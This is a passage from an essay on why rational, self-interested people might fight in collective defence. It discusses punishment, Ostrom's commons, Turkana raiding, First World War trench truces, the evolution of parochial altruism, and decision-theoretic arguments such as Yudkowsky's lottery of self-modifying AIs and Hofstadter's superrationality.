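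If they can't see who fought, they know only whether the city survived, and one absentee lowers its chance of survival from 100% to 99.9%. He saves 9.9 and runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing his future gains. That risk deters him only if *d* is at least 0.991, which means he expects more than a hundred further campaigns. Watching everyone is also harder in a large group. The review *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* notes that keeping everyone informed of everyone else's reputation takes much more effort as the group grows.

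Even when citizens can see who is missing, they may mistake the reason. Suppose each citizen has a one in a thousand chance of falling ill on the day, and his neighbours can't tell illness from cowardice. With 1,000 citizens, there is a 63% chance that at least one is missing. If they stick to their rule, there is an 86% chance that they will have abandoned their defence after two campaigns. They could agree to overlook up to ten absentees, but then each would want to be one of the ten. Boyd and Richerson, in *Large-scale cooperation in small-scale foraging societies*, think this is why reciprocity works only in very small groups. People who cooperate conditionally have to be intolerant of defection, which makes them very sensitive to errors in a large group.

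The threat is also hard to believe. Once one man has shirked, the rule requires the other 999 to let the city fall. They might do so if each expected the rest to stay at home. But they would all do better to meet, forgive him and keep fighting, which would give them 90 each, and a man who expects to be forgiven has no reason to fear the threat.

A high risk of death makes cooperation harder to sustain, because it lowers *d* for the man who fights. Suppose wounds, hardship and lost income in a harsher campaign reduce each fighter's payoff by 60, and three in ten fighters die. A fighter then gets 40 per campaign, so *d* has to be at least 0.6. His chance of being alive next summer is only 0.7, so even if he is perfectly patient, he has to be about 86% sure that there will be another campaign. If half the fighters die, *d* cannot exceed 0.5, which is too low however patient he is. The argument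 therefore applies much better to border skirmishes than to a last stand.

### Punishing the shirker and sparing the city

The political scientist Robert Axelrod made conditional cooperation famous in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He had invited researchers to submit computer programs that would play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another in pairs. The winner was "tit for tat", which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. Withdrawing cooperation in a pair hurts the player who defected, but in a city it hurts everyone, including those who cooperated, which is why Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, call its side-effects "devastating".

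It makes more sense to penalise the shirker alone. If a hundred neighbours each refuse him a favour worth 0.1, he loses 10, slightly more than the 9.9 he saved by staying at home. The city keeps its defence, and if the neighbours punish him by mistake, they have wronged only one man and can make it up to him.

This brings back the second-order free-rider problem, and here there are no hired guards to reduce it. Suppose a citizen loses 1 by confronting a shirker, and gains 0.1 for each later campaign that the shirker fights in but would otherwise have missed. The citizen breaks even only if there are ten such campaigns.

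That may not be absurd among people who spend their lives together. Krasnow and colleagues ran simulations in which a free rider, once punished, cooperates whenever the person who punished him is present. Most earlier models made punishers punish every free rider every time. Here each agent's probability of punishing could evolve to any value, so the members of a group shared the work. Both punishment and cooperation evolved, although only individual advantage counted. But the largest simulated groups had 25 members, and Boyd and Richerson cite an estimate that in warfare the free-rider problem among punishers can start to matter at about three dozen people. So the two sides disagree less than they seem to, at least about war. Self-interested punishment might sustain cooperation in a patrol, but neither side gives much reason to think it would work for a thousand citizens.

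Boyd and Richerson raise another difficulty, which is that people can use punishment to enforce anything, including a rule about clothes. In the model of Krasnow and colleagues, agents could not punish cooperators, but people in laboratory experiments sometimes do.

### Ostrom's commons

Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) is the best-known evidence that people can solve these problems without relying on a state. She compared communities that had managed pastures, forests and irrigation canals for generations with others that had failed. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed over the winter. The official who enforced the rule could keep half of the fines, which gave him a personal incentive to catch violations. In the irrigated districts around Valencia, farmers took water in turn, so each watched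 the one before him while he waited, without any extra effort.

Ostrom listed eight conditions that the lasting arrangements tended to meet. In 2010, Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies and found the list well supported on the whole. War meets some of the conditions much better than others.

| Ostrom's condition | A threatened town | An army in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on who belongs | Yes | Yes |
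| Burdens that suit local conditions and match benefits | Partly: the rich have more to lose | Poorly: the front line bears most of the danger |
| Members help to make the rules | If it has an assembly | Rarely |
| Monitors are members or answer to them | Yes, on a wall | Comrades watch, but officers answer to their superiors |
| Penalties that start small | Risky, if one lapse can lose a gate | Risky, for the same reason |
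| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Until the siege begins | Only within small units |
| Outside authorities let members organise | If it governs itself | No |
| Small groups nested in larger ones | Yes, if each district guards its own stretch of wall | Yes |

A self-governing town fits this list fairly well, but an army fits it badly except in its smallest units. Small penalties can still enforce everyday duties. A man who sleeps through one watch can be fined a small amount, as a herdsman can for grazing one cow too many, but a small fine will not stop men from fleeing a cavalry charge, because they fear the charge more.

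The list also leaves out the time it takes to develop good rules. Ostrom's villagers improved theirs by trial and error over centuries, and a bad rule might ruin a season's grass. A town that misjudges its rules for manning the walls may fall before it can correct them. Unlike the villagers, it also faces an enemy who is looking for the weak point in its arrangements.

### Raiding among the Turkana

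The closest thing to a test in war comes from the Turkana, herders in northern Kenya who have no central government of their own and raid neighbouring peoples for cattle. For *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare* (2011), the anthropologists Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd interviewed 118 men and collected accounts of 88 recent raids. According to the paper's supporting information, Mathew spent nine and a half months in the field between 2008 and 2010. She recruited the men in a town near the ethnic border, where nomadic herders came to trade and water their animals, because the danger of raids made the surrounding settlements unsafe to work in.

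The warriors in a raiding party are neither kin nor daily companions. Howe (2015), in *Anthropologist explores warfare as a form of cooperation*, reports that parties average 300 warriors, many of them strangers to one another, who carry assault rifles and travel up to 60 miles. Each has about a 1% risk of being killed on a raid. This risk barely changes *d* from one raid to the next, but it accumulates, so a man who went on thirty raids would have roughly a one in four chance of being killed. Howe reports that warfare between tribes accounts for half of all deaths among adult men.

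In 43% of the raids at least one man deserted before the fighting, and in 45% somebody behaved badly enough during the raid to deserve punishment. These are percentages of raids, so the share of men who desert could be tiny. If 300 men each decided independently, a desertion rate of about one in 530 would produce the 43%. The true rate is higher if friends leave together. Either way, if the Turkana had followed the city's rule and given up raiding after the first desertion, they would have stopped after two or three raids.

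When a man is accused of cowardice or desertion, the community discusses the case. If it finds him guilty, the men of his own age group usually tie him to a tree and beat him. They may also fine him an animal, which he has to slaughter for them. Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, add that he may find it harder to get help when he needs it. Mathew and Boyd conclude that punishment sustains the raids "at least in part", and that the norms benefit the whole ethnic group of half a million, sometimes at the expense of smaller groups within it.

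This is strong evidence that several hundred people can take part in dangerous fighting together without a state, but weaker evidence that punishment makes them do it. The accounts come from interviews, and nobody has compared the Turkana with otherwise similar herders who don't punish cowards. Raiders can also bring home cattle, an incentive that men defending a wall don't have. In many small societies the keenest men seem to do much of the fighting without anyone compelling the rest, as in what Olson called a privileged group. The review *When cooperation begets cooperation* describes raiders who are free to drop out before a raid and often do. Among the Waorani of Ecuador, two men took part in or provoked the vast majority of raids until their enemies killed them.

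The Turkana are not unusual in punishing people on behalf of others. Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues, in *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, coded ethnographic texts on 60 largely nonindustrial societies and found third-party punishment in about 94% of them. But their definition includes gossip and ridicule and covers offences of every kind, so the figure does not show how many societies beat people for cowardice. Boyd and Richerson also collect cases of large-scale cooperation among hunter-gatherers, including a caribou drive near the Coppermine River in 1771 that involved 350 to 600 people. A caribou drive is much safer than a raid, though, and they admit that they looked for cases where they expected to find them.

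### Why the age-mates bother

Beating a coward takes time and makes an enemy, so a Turkana warrior might prefer to leave it to others. In *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, Mathew studied what people thought of warriors who did this. She told Turkana men and women invented stories about warriors. In one, Etabo sees a man of his own age group hide during a raid and does nothing about it. In another, Losike sees the same thing and tells his age-mates, who join him in beating the coward. She then asked whether each warrior had done right, whether people would criticise him, and whether the listener would help him on the road or let him marry their daughter.

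They disapproved much more of Etabo than of Losike, and even more strongly of a warrior who had a coward beaten too severely or falsely accused a man who had fought well. Further versions of the story, in the appendix to Mathew's paper, show that the procedure mattered a great deal. Listeners tended to think it wrong for a man to beat a coward alone without consulting anyone, or for a different age group to step in. They also expected a coward to be more willing to help Losike in future if Losike spared him, so punishing does seem to have a downside for the punisher.

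In principle this avoids an endless chain of enforcers, because the same people disapprove of cowards and of those who let them go unpunished, for similar reasons. The procedure also addresses the worry that punishers will target the wrong people, because a man needs his age-mates' agreement before he can physically punish anyone.

But Mathew found no reports of anyone directly punishing a man like Etabo. She suggests that such men may be rare or hard to spot, or that milder consequences are enough, since joining a beating is a much smaller burden than joining a raid. Both explanations are plausible, but it is also possible, though less convenient for the argument, that people who say they would shun Etabo would still let him marry their daughters.

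In *Turkana warriors' call to arms*, Mathew (2022) examined an earlier stage, how a party forms. She used warriors' accounts of 54 battles to describe what set each one off, how men recruited others and urged them on, and who led them. The warriors are volunteers, raised without a formal hierarchy. How the party forms matters because the folk theorem allows many possible outcomes, and a man will set out only if he expects a few hundred others to join him. Punishment afterwards can't create that expectation on its own.

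Laboratory experiments, played for small sums of money, give a more mixed picture of punishment between equals. Gross, Méder and colleagues (*Building the Leviathan*, 2016) found that punishment failed to overcome free-riding until players could transfer their power to punish to someone else. Cooperative players who did not want to punish then gave their power to those who did, and the groups sustained cooperation. Diekmann and Przepiorka (*Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, 2015) found that groups tacitly left punishing to their strongest member, even when that member lost money by it. These results partly explain where enforcers come from, which the argument for coercion left open. They also suggest that a city which began with neighbours punishing one another might soon acquire a ruler.

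Paying enforcers may reduce cooperation. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, found that when third parties earned money by punishing, the people they punished contributed less afterwards. Alam and Rai think that when the punisher is paid, people no longer take the punishment as a sign that they have broken a shared rule. Yet the official in Törbel kept half the fines, and Mathew's listeners hardly minded if the age-mates got a meal out of the coward's animal. Perhaps people accept a punisher's profit when they have already agreed on the rule and on who may enforce it.

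### Truces in the trenches

Repeated dealings can also stop people fighting. In *Trench Warfare 1914–1918* (1980), the sociologist Tony Ashworth used diaries, letters and veterans' memories to describe what British soldiers called "live and let live", in which the two sides on quiet stretches of the Western Front avoided hurting each other for weeks at a time. They held their fire at mealtimes, and gunners shelled the same spot at the same hour so that everyone could keep clear of it. Ashworth roughly estimated that this happened in about a third of British divisions' tours in the trenches.

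Axelrod saw these truces as a repeated prisoner's dilemma between the small units facing each other. On any one day each side would do better to weaken the enemy, but over several weeks both did better if neither tried. The truces met all the conditions that are hard for a city to meet, because there were only two sides, each could see what the other was doing, and both would still be there the next day. The threat of retaliation was easy to believe because each side could shell the roads that carried the other's food. Snipers sometimes showed what they could do by firing at one spot on a wall until they had made a hole in it. When one side broke the truce, the other often hit back two or three times as hard, and then both went quiet again.

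The statistician Andrew Gelman has objected that this may not have been a prisoner's dilemma. A soldier who puts his head up to shoot risks his own life, and killing one German hardly makes him safer, so he may be better off not shooting even if he will never see these Germans again. That seems right for many individual riflemen, but it fits less well with the warning shots and reprisals, which make sense only if soldiers were thinking about what the other side would do next.

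On either account, the soldiers were cooperating with the enemy at the expense of their own army. A quiet sector let the Germans move men and shells to a busier one, where other British soldiers had to face them. Mutual pressure within the unit could also help keep a sector quiet, because a man who shot to kill brought shells down on his friends, which gave them good reason to stop him. The folk theorem allows for both this outcome and a well-defended city, since soldiers who meet repeatedly can enforce either a truce or fighting.

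Generals found it hard to stop the truces because a unit could fire plenty of ammunition and deliberately miss. According to Axelrod, they succeeded by ordering raids on the enemy's trenches by parties of ten to two hundred men. A unit couldn't fake a raid, since headquarters expected prisoners or bodies. The raids also ruined the trust between the two sides, because neither could tell when the next would come, and men who had lost friends in one wanted revenge.

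## The argument from loyalty and concern for others

The third answer is that the free-rider argument wrongly assumes each person compares only his own danger with his own share of the benefit. People also care about their families, their comrades and sometimes their whole city. Men who join a trench raid to avenge a friend, for example, are not trying to keep themselves safe. Someone who cares enough about others will fight even if nobody can punish or reward him.

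Such a person is rational in game theory's wide sense, which takes preferences as given and requires only that they be consistent. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C, and a devoted citizen can meet this condition as easily as a selfish one. Whether rational people can sustain a war effort then depends partly on how much they care about one another and how widely that concern extends.

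### How much concern is enough

In the city of 1,000, a citizen who fights adds 0.1 to the prospects of every citizen, himself included, and loses 10. Suppose he counts each fellow citizen's gain at a fraction *w* of his own. If *w* is 0 he is selfish, and if it is 1 he cares about each of them as much as about himself. The 999 others gain 99.9 between them, so by his own lights he does better to fight if

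0.1 + 99.9*w* > 10,

which means a *w* above 0.099. He has to be willing to give up 1 whenever this brings a fellow citizen slightly more than 10.

This calculation is the same whatever the others do. If every citizen cares this much, each does better by fighting, so they are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. Their concern gives each of them a stake of just over 10,000 in the city's survival, the same stake that would make a king fight for selfish reasons.

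People in a larger country don't have to love one another much more if a fighter's effect shrinks in proportion to the population, because the number of people who benefit grows at the same rate. In a population of *N*, each fighter adds 1/*N* to the chance of survival, and the others together gain 100(*N* − 1)/*N*, which approaches 100 as *N* grows. The weight each fighter gives to others' welfare has to exceed (*N* − 10)/(10(*N* − 1)).

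| Population | Percentage points one fighter adds to the chance of survival | Weight above which he does better to fight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.091 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.099 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | just under 0.1 |

The weight needed can be lower in a larger population if the enemy's army stays the same size. Suppose 10,000 citizens face an enemy that 1,000 defenders can certainly stop. Each of the first 1,000 fighters still adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of stopping it, but for ten times as many people, so a weight of about 0.01 is enough. But concern for others gives nobody a reason to join an army that already has more recruits than it can arm.

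The more demanding requirement is that people care about strangers. A citizen who gives a weight of 0.5 to each of 30 relatives and friends, and none to anyone else, values his own contribution at only 1.6, or 0.0016 in a country of a million. So affection for the people he knows won't motivate him to defend a large country in this way, though it may motivate him much more within a small unit, where one man's conduct can decide whether his comrades live.

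The weight a citizen gives to others' welfare also has to rise with the danger. In an assault that will kill half the attackers, a citizen who values his life at 200 expects to lose 100. That is as much as the whole city gains from his joining, so he will join only if he cares about every other citizen as much as about himself.

Weaker loyalty can still lower the wage the state must pay. With a weight of 0.05, a citizen values his contribution at about 5.1, so he will fight for a wage of 5, which would be too low to persuade a selfish man.

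### How concern for the group might have evolved

People who die for strangers tend to leave fewer children than people who stay at home, so it is puzzling that anyone cares this much about others. The biologist W. D. Hamilton's best-known answer was kinship. Under his rule, which Smith explains in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* (2020), a behaviour can spread if *rB* is greater than *C*. *C* is the individual's loss in lifetime reproductive success, *B* is the gain to others, and *r* measures how much more likely than average those others are to share the trait. The value of *r* is 0.5 for full siblings and 0.125 for first cousins.

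If the city's payoffs stood for offspring, *B* would be 99.9 and *C* would be 9.9, so *r* would have to be at least 0.099, which first cousins would just exceed. For a thousand people grouped at random, *r* would be zero, and selfishness would spread.

Darwin suggested that tribes with more brave and loyal members would defeat the others. The economists Choi and Bowles (2007) simulated this idea on a computer in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*. Each simulated person separately inherits whether he is altruistic and whether he is parochial or tolerant. An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which he shares equally with the other 25 members of his generation in the group, so he gets back less than 0.001. A parochial person is hostile to other groups, while a tolerant person gains 0.001 from each tolerant member of a neighbouring group when the two groups are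 at peace.

| | Parochial | Tolerant |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist | Helps the group, provokes outsiders and fights them | Helps the group, gains from outsiders, does not fight |
| Not an altruist | Provokes outsiders but leaves the fighting to others | Gains from both the group and outsiders, gives nothing |

Altruism and parochialism would each die out without the other. Altruists do worse than the free riders in their own group. Parochial people who won't fight lose up to 0.026 from peaceful dealings, and their group gains nothing from their hostility. But when the same people have both traits, a group may have enough fighters to conquer its neighbours.

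In each generation, the simulation pairs off 20 groups. The fewer tolerant members two paired groups have, the more likely they are to be hostile. If half of each group is tolerant, the chance is 75%. Hostility leads to war only if one side looks likely to win, so the chance that a hostile pair goes to war equals the difference between their shares of parochial altruists. If the shares are 60% and 30%, that chance is 30%. A war kills 14% of the fighters on both sides and ends in either a draw or a win for the stronger side. If the stronger side wins, it also kills 75% of the surviving losers, and its own offspring take their places. People then share the benefits of altruism within their group and have children in proportion to their payoffs. A quarter of the young move to another group at random.

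Over thousands of generations, the population spends most of its time in either a peaceful or a warlike state. In the peaceful state, about 15% of people are altruists and about 15% are parochial. In the warlike state, both figures are about 85%, and three-quarters of meetings between groups are hostile. The population can switch from peace to war in under 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

Even in the warlike condition, a parochial altruist would leave more offspring if he were a different type. The trait survives because evenly matched groups avoid war. Parochial altruists therefore mostly fight groups that have fewer of them, and most of the people who benefit from their courage are also parochial altruists.

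This explanation of loyalty is rather uncomfortable, since in the model the people who will die for their city are also the people who start its wars. But the model partly assumes this. A tolerant altruist never fights, even when raiders attack his home, so the model excludes anyone who would defend his city but leave the neighbours alone. Rusch (2014), in *The Two Sides of Warfare*, used an extended model that treated attack and defence separately, and found that altruism was more likely to evolve for defence.

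### Group selection and the numbers behind it

Many biologists distrust explanations in which a trait spreads because it helps the group. Selfish people can move into an altruistic group and out-reproduce its members, and Smith thinks human migration has been too high for genetic selection between groups to matter much. Choi and Bowles allowed for a lot of migration, but found that parochial altruists became rarer when people moved more often or groups were larger.

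In *War and the evolution of belligerence and bravery*, Lehmann and Feldman reached a similar result through kinship. In their model, groups that exchange few members consist partly of relatives, so a brave man helps others who carry the same genes. Victory can bring mates for the men or territory for the women, and either can favour bravery, even in large groups. Smith regards group selection and kin selection as two descriptions of one process, which would make the term "group selection" less of a problem than the numbers, but theorists dispute how far the equivalence goes.

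In *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, Bowles (2009) estimated the greatest reproductive loss that altruists could bear without dying out, given how deadly war was and how much groups differed genetically. He applied the calculation to three Aboriginal peoples of Arnhem Land in northern Australia. Among the Murngin, where war caused about 21% of deaths, altruists could give up about 13% of their expected offspring, compared with about 3% among the Anbara, where war caused 4.5% of deaths.

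These figures are for groups of 26, in which an altruist noticeably improves his own chance of being on the winning side. In very large groups his effect on that chance is negligible, and the figures fall to about 7% and 1.5%. So roughly half of the sacrifice that Bowles's small groups could support comes from the same kind of self-interest that makes residents of the hamlet of five fight.

Bowles estimated from 23 archaeological and ethnographic sources that war caused about 14% of deaths among hunter-gatherers. Estimates from individual sources ranged from zero at a site in Niger to 46% at one in Nubia. He admits that archaeologists may prefer to publish violent burials. But many wounds leave no trace on a skeleton, and fewer than a third of the arrows that army surgeons recorded in the American Indian Wars had struck bone.

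In a 2013 survey, Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg found 148 killings in accounts of 21 mobile foraging societies. They classed only about a third as killings between groups and concluded that such people were not particularly warlike. In *Myths About the Evolution of War*, the anthropologist Luke Glowacki went back to their sources and found that a society had scored zero if the chosen text described no specific killing, even if it described war in general. The Andaman Islanders, for example, scored zero although the text describes raiders rushing a sleeping camp at dawn and shooting as many men as they could.

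Glowacki also doesn't treat everyone's ancestors as warriors. *The controversial origins of war and peace* (2024) concludes that both small-scale war and cooperation between groups are older than farming. That makes the model possible but doesn't establish a death rate, which matters because in Bowles's formula the sacrifice that altruists can bear rises in proportion to war deaths. Choi and Bowles's simulation has more room for error, because war in its warlike condition kills only 3.6% of the population per generation, less than a third of the rate they took from the evidence.

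War may also not be what made humans cooperative. *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* notes that theories that war did so assume fighting between groups was uniquely intense in humans, although chimpanzees behave similarly in some relevant ways. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* mentions two rival explanations, that humans learned to cooperate by raising children together or by finding food together.

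### Loyalty as something people learn

Choi and Bowles acknowledge that nobody has found the genes in their model, and that teaching can redirect or override hostility to outsiders. *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, 2025) reports that most scholars now find the genetic reading implausible. The alternative is that people learn both traits, and that the same process works through customs. This avoids part of the migration problem, because newcomers can adopt a group's customs but not its genes.

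If people learn parochial altruism from war, those who have seen more of it should be more generous to their own group and favour it more strongly over others. Böhm and colleagues tested this among the Nyangatom of Ethiopia, who regularly fight neighbouring peoples. People near the border gave more to an unknown fellow Nyangatom than people several days' walk inland did, but they did not favour him over an enemy any more strongly. In the United States, the researchers compared how the same people treated groups they saw as in more or less serious conflict with their own. Favouritism rose a little with the seriousness of the conflict, but generosity did not change. Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann report in *Parochial Altruism* (2016) that Silva and Mace found people in Northern Ireland gave less to charity during an outbreak of violence, even to institutions on their own side.

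Loyalty to one's own group and hostility to outsiders don't seem to go together within a person either. In all but one of the five studies by Böhm and colleagues, people who were more generous to their own group tended to favour it *less* over outsiders. Among the Nyangatom there was no connection. *Perceived inequality and variability in the expression of parochial altruism* (2025), a study of Afrocolombian and Emberá communities in Colombia, found that favouritism, where it occurred, seemed to follow beliefs about which group was in greater economic need. This is evidence against the claim that loyalty and hostility always occur together, which is encouraging for a city that wants defenders who won't also start wars.

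### Would enforcement do the same work?

Selfish people might have fought the same wars if they punished one another. Lopez (2017), in *The Evolutionary Psychology of War*, considers punishment necessary for sustaining cooperation in war. Smith argues that people often shape their group's rules for selfish reasons, and that these rules tend to help the group during conflict because each member's fate then depends on everyone else's. The Turkana beat cowards, so they fit this account better than they fit Choi and Bowles's simulation, which contains no punishment.

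But the two explanations can also support each other. A selfish citizen who loses 1 by confronting a shirker needs ten later campaigns to break even. If he gives everyone else, including the shirker, a weight of slightly more than 0.01, a single campaign is enough. He would need about ten times as much concern for others to fight voluntarily, so people may be loyal enough to confront shirkers even when they are too selfish to fight for one another.

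### Is loyalty just a label?

Loyalty cannot explain why a man fought if the only evidence of his loyalty is that he fought. Researchers can avoid this circularity by measuring people's concern for others in one setting and using it to predict what they do in another.

Böhm and colleagues did this with two sets of choices about money. People first divided money between themselves and an unknown member of their own group, then between a member of their own group and a member of a rival one. Because their own money was not at stake in the second set, even a selfish person's answers could show which group he preferred. German students who repeated the exercise two weeks later gave fairly similar answers.

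The researchers then had 193 supporters of two rival German football clubs play a different game, in which they could keep their money or spend it on helping their own side and harming the other. Those who had been more generous to their own group spent more, and so did those who had favoured it more strongly. These two measures, together with age and gender, explained about 12% of the variation in what people spent. In a similar game with 425 supporters of the two main American parties, they explained only 4%. So the concern for others that people show in one game helps predict what they do in another, but it predicts rather poorly what any one person will do, at least for small sums of money.

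Loyalty is only one of the motives that can make people fight. In *Intergroup conflict*, De Dreu and Triki (2022) distinguish five influences on the decision to fight: material gain, status within the group, concern for one's own side, concern for the enemy, and the threat the enemy poses. Leaders can act on several of these by promising plunder, honouring the brave, holding rituals that bind people together, or making speeches that stir up hatred. Such rituals and speeches are attempts to change people's preferences, which game theory takes as given.

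### What loyalty predicts

Concern for others should make people work when nobody is watching. A loyal sentry stays awake because the city may fall if he sleeps, so he does not need the threat of inspection that keeps a selfish sentry awake. Citizens with a weight above 0.099 will also fight in a campaign that they know is the last, so their cooperation does not unravel backwards from that campaign as it does among selfish people.

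This argument holds only while the outcome of the war is uncertain. Once victory or defeat is certain, further fighting does nothing for the city, and a citizen who cares only about what happens to people has no reason to die for it. Soldiers who still fight may be protecting the men beside them, keeping a promise or obeying officers they fear.

Loyalty should also make an army less likely to collapse when it is losing. Under the earlier penalty, which shirkers escaped if the city fell, selfish citizens would fight only if more than 495 others did. Citizens who give others' welfare a weight of 0.04 need only about 295. The threat of punishment still weakens as the army shrinks, but each fighter's value to the others doesn't fall.

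A successful defence protects everyone, while raiders can often keep what they take. Lopez therefore expected people's willingness to defend to depend on the group's gain, and their willingness to attack to depend on their own. In his survey experiments, people did respond differently to attack and defence. Rusch (2013), in *Asymmetries in Altruistic Behavior During Violent Intergroup Conflict*, examined cases from twentieth-century wars and found that soldiers seemed to act altruistically towards comrades more often when they were under attack. The loyalty view predicts this pattern, though soldiers under attack may simply have more comrades to rescue.

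Self-interest can also explain most of this behaviour. The sentry may worry that someone will find out later, and a man who fights in the last campaign still has to live among his neighbours afterwards. Better evidence of loyalty or concern for others would come from people who take risks in secret, late in a war that is still undecided, when they have no reputation to protect and expect no further campaigns.

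## The argument that rational agents would agree to fight and keep the agreement

Coercion, repeated dealings and loyalty all change what a citizen gains or loses by staying at home. The fourth answer keeps the payoffs the same. Its defenders accept that a selfish citizen is 9.9 better off at home whatever the others do, but deny that this makes staying at home rational. They think rational people would agree to fight and would keep the agreement when the enemy came, even if nobody was watching and there would be no later campaign.

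### Yudkowsky's Bayesians and barbarians

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this idea to war in a 2009 essay, *Bayesians vs. Barbarians*. He imagines barbarians attacking a country of "rationalists", people who try to reason well about evidence and choice, and begins with the case that the rationalists would lose. The barbarians expect a reward in the afterlife for courage, obey their leader and burn anyone who holds back supplies. Each rationalist sees nothing to gain from dying in battle and hopes that others will do the fighting. Each civilian keeps his sausage instead of giving it to the soldiers, because one sausage will almost certainly not decide the war, and the barbarians win. Yudkowsky wrote that if rationalists were bound to lose wars, he could not in good conscience encourage people to become rational.

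Yudkowsky's reply starts from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first analysed in print in 1969. A being that predicts people's choices very well offers a player two boxes. One is open and contains $1,000. The other is closed, and contains $1 million if the being predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that he would take both. The money is already in place, so taking both boxes gets him $1,000 more whatever the closed one contains. But if the predictions are right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000. He would take only the closed box.

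Yudkowsky thinks about voting in the same way. If a candidate wins by 100,000 votes to 99,998, any one supporter could have stayed at home without changing the result, but he denies that all 100,000 were therefore irrational to vote. He argues that rational agents can coordinate whenever they expect to do better by it. If they all use his kind of decision theory and know this about one another, they will reach a Pareto optimum, where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off, even if that outcome is not a Nash equilibrium.

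Yudkowsky illustrates this with a community of AIs that can rewrite their own code. Each would rather be a civilian than a soldier, but all prefer fighting to surrender. They choose their soldiers by a lottery none of them can predict. Before the draw, each AI changes its code so that, if chosen, it will fight in whatever way helps the community most, even if that means dying. He adds that an agent with the right decision theory would fight without having to change its code.

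Human beings can't read one another's code, but Yudkowsky replies that they are rarely in a pure prisoner's dilemma, because they have reputations, care about other people and can set up incentives. He thinks ordinary people would volunteer if their schools did not teach them that rational people let each other down. If too few volunteered, the people could hold a lottery, and agree beforehand to give the chosen soldiers drugs for courage and shoot any who ran away. Each person would accept this before the draw because it gave him the best chance of surviving.

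Yudkowsky's lottery is for people who would all choose it themselves. He does not defend conscription as states practise it. He calls drafts "a tool of kings" and thinks the Americans who fled to Canada to avoid serving in Vietnam were right.

He treats orders much as he treats the draw. Soldiers who all understand strategy may each have a better idea than the captain's, but if they each act on their own idea, they become an uncoordinated mob and the enemy slaughters them. Rational soldiers would therefore commit to obeying the captain unless they found a better way of deciding together. If they couldn't rely on themselves to keep that commitment, they would agree in advance to shoot anyone who disobeyed.

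### The draft lottery in numbers

Suppose the city of 1,000 needs 600 defenders, and its citizens care only about staying alive. If 600 fight, they are certain to hold the walls, but a fifth of them die. Each missing defender lowers the chance of holding out by 1/600. If the city surrenders or falls, the enemy kills half its people.

Before the draw, each citizen has a 60% chance of having to fight, and those who fight have a 20% chance of dying, so each citizen's overall risk of death is 12%. Under surrender it would be 50%, so everyone votes for the lottery. The lottery is also better than requiring everybody to fight, if a fifth of the fighters would still die, because each citizen's risk would then be 20%.

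After the draw, 400 citizens are safe and 600 face a 20% risk. If one of the 600 slips away and the others stay, the city has a one in 600 chance of falling, so his risk is less than 0.1%. But if all 600 slip away, the city falls and each of them faces a 50% risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* entry covers such problems, in which each choice in a series seems to serve a person's concerns but the series as a whole does not.

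Decision theorists disagree about what a drawn citizen should do. Under causal decision theory, the standard view, he should compare what his choices would cause. His desertion would not cause anyone else to desert, so he deserts, just as he would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Under evidential decision theory, he should compare what he would expect to happen if he learned that he had made each choice. If the drawn citizens think very much alike, his own desertion is strong evidence that the rest will desert too, so he compares 50% with 20% and fights.

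Yudkowsky rejects both theories as usually formulated. He wants a theory that is reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent who uses it would never wish to replace it. Such an agent fights because it compares 12% with 50% and chooses the policy that would have been best before the draw.

The evidential and policy views give different answers if the battle is more dangerous than surrender. Suppose that three in five of the fighters die. Before the draw, each citizen then has a 36% chance of dying, so everyone still votes for the lottery. But a drawn citizen has a 60% chance of dying if he and the others fight, and a 50% chance if they all desert.

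| How a drawn citizen decides | If a fifth of fighters die | If three-fifths die |
|---|---|---|
| By what his own choice causes | Under 0.1% against 20%: deserts | Under 0.1% against 60%: deserts |
| By what his choice indicates, if all the drawn decide alike | 20% against 50%: fights | 60% against 50%: deserts |
| By the best policy before the draw | 12% against 50%: fights | 36% against 50%: fights |

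The lottery is worth agreeing to if fewer than about 83% of the fighters die. But once more than half die, keeping the agreement means accepting a worse chance than surrender would have given.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that an army chosen at random would lose to one of the young and strong. Yudkowsky agreed that this complicates the problem. If only 600 citizens are fit to fight and everyone knows who they are, those 600 know before any draw that they would be chosen. They would still agree to fight at a risk of 20%, but at 60% they would vote to surrender.

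Deciding before the draw also doesn't remove the free-rider problem. A selfish AI that used causal decision theory would want all the others to change their code while it left its own alone, because that would reduce its risk from 12% to almost nothing. The AIs could avoid this by making the agreement take effect only if all of them are bound, since a single refusal would then leave them all facing a 50% risk. But as Olson pointed out about pledges, any member of such a group can hold out for a bribe.

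### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made a similar argument in *Scientific American* in 1983, in columns he reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). He considered perfectly rational people who all know that the others are perfectly rational and who face the same choice. If reasoning leads to an answer, they must all reach it, just as two schoolchildren who have never met will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. So either they all cooperate or they all defect. Each does better if they all cooperate, so each cooperates. Hofstadter called people who reason like this "superrational". Superrational citizens of the original city would all fight, just as a thousand replicas would.

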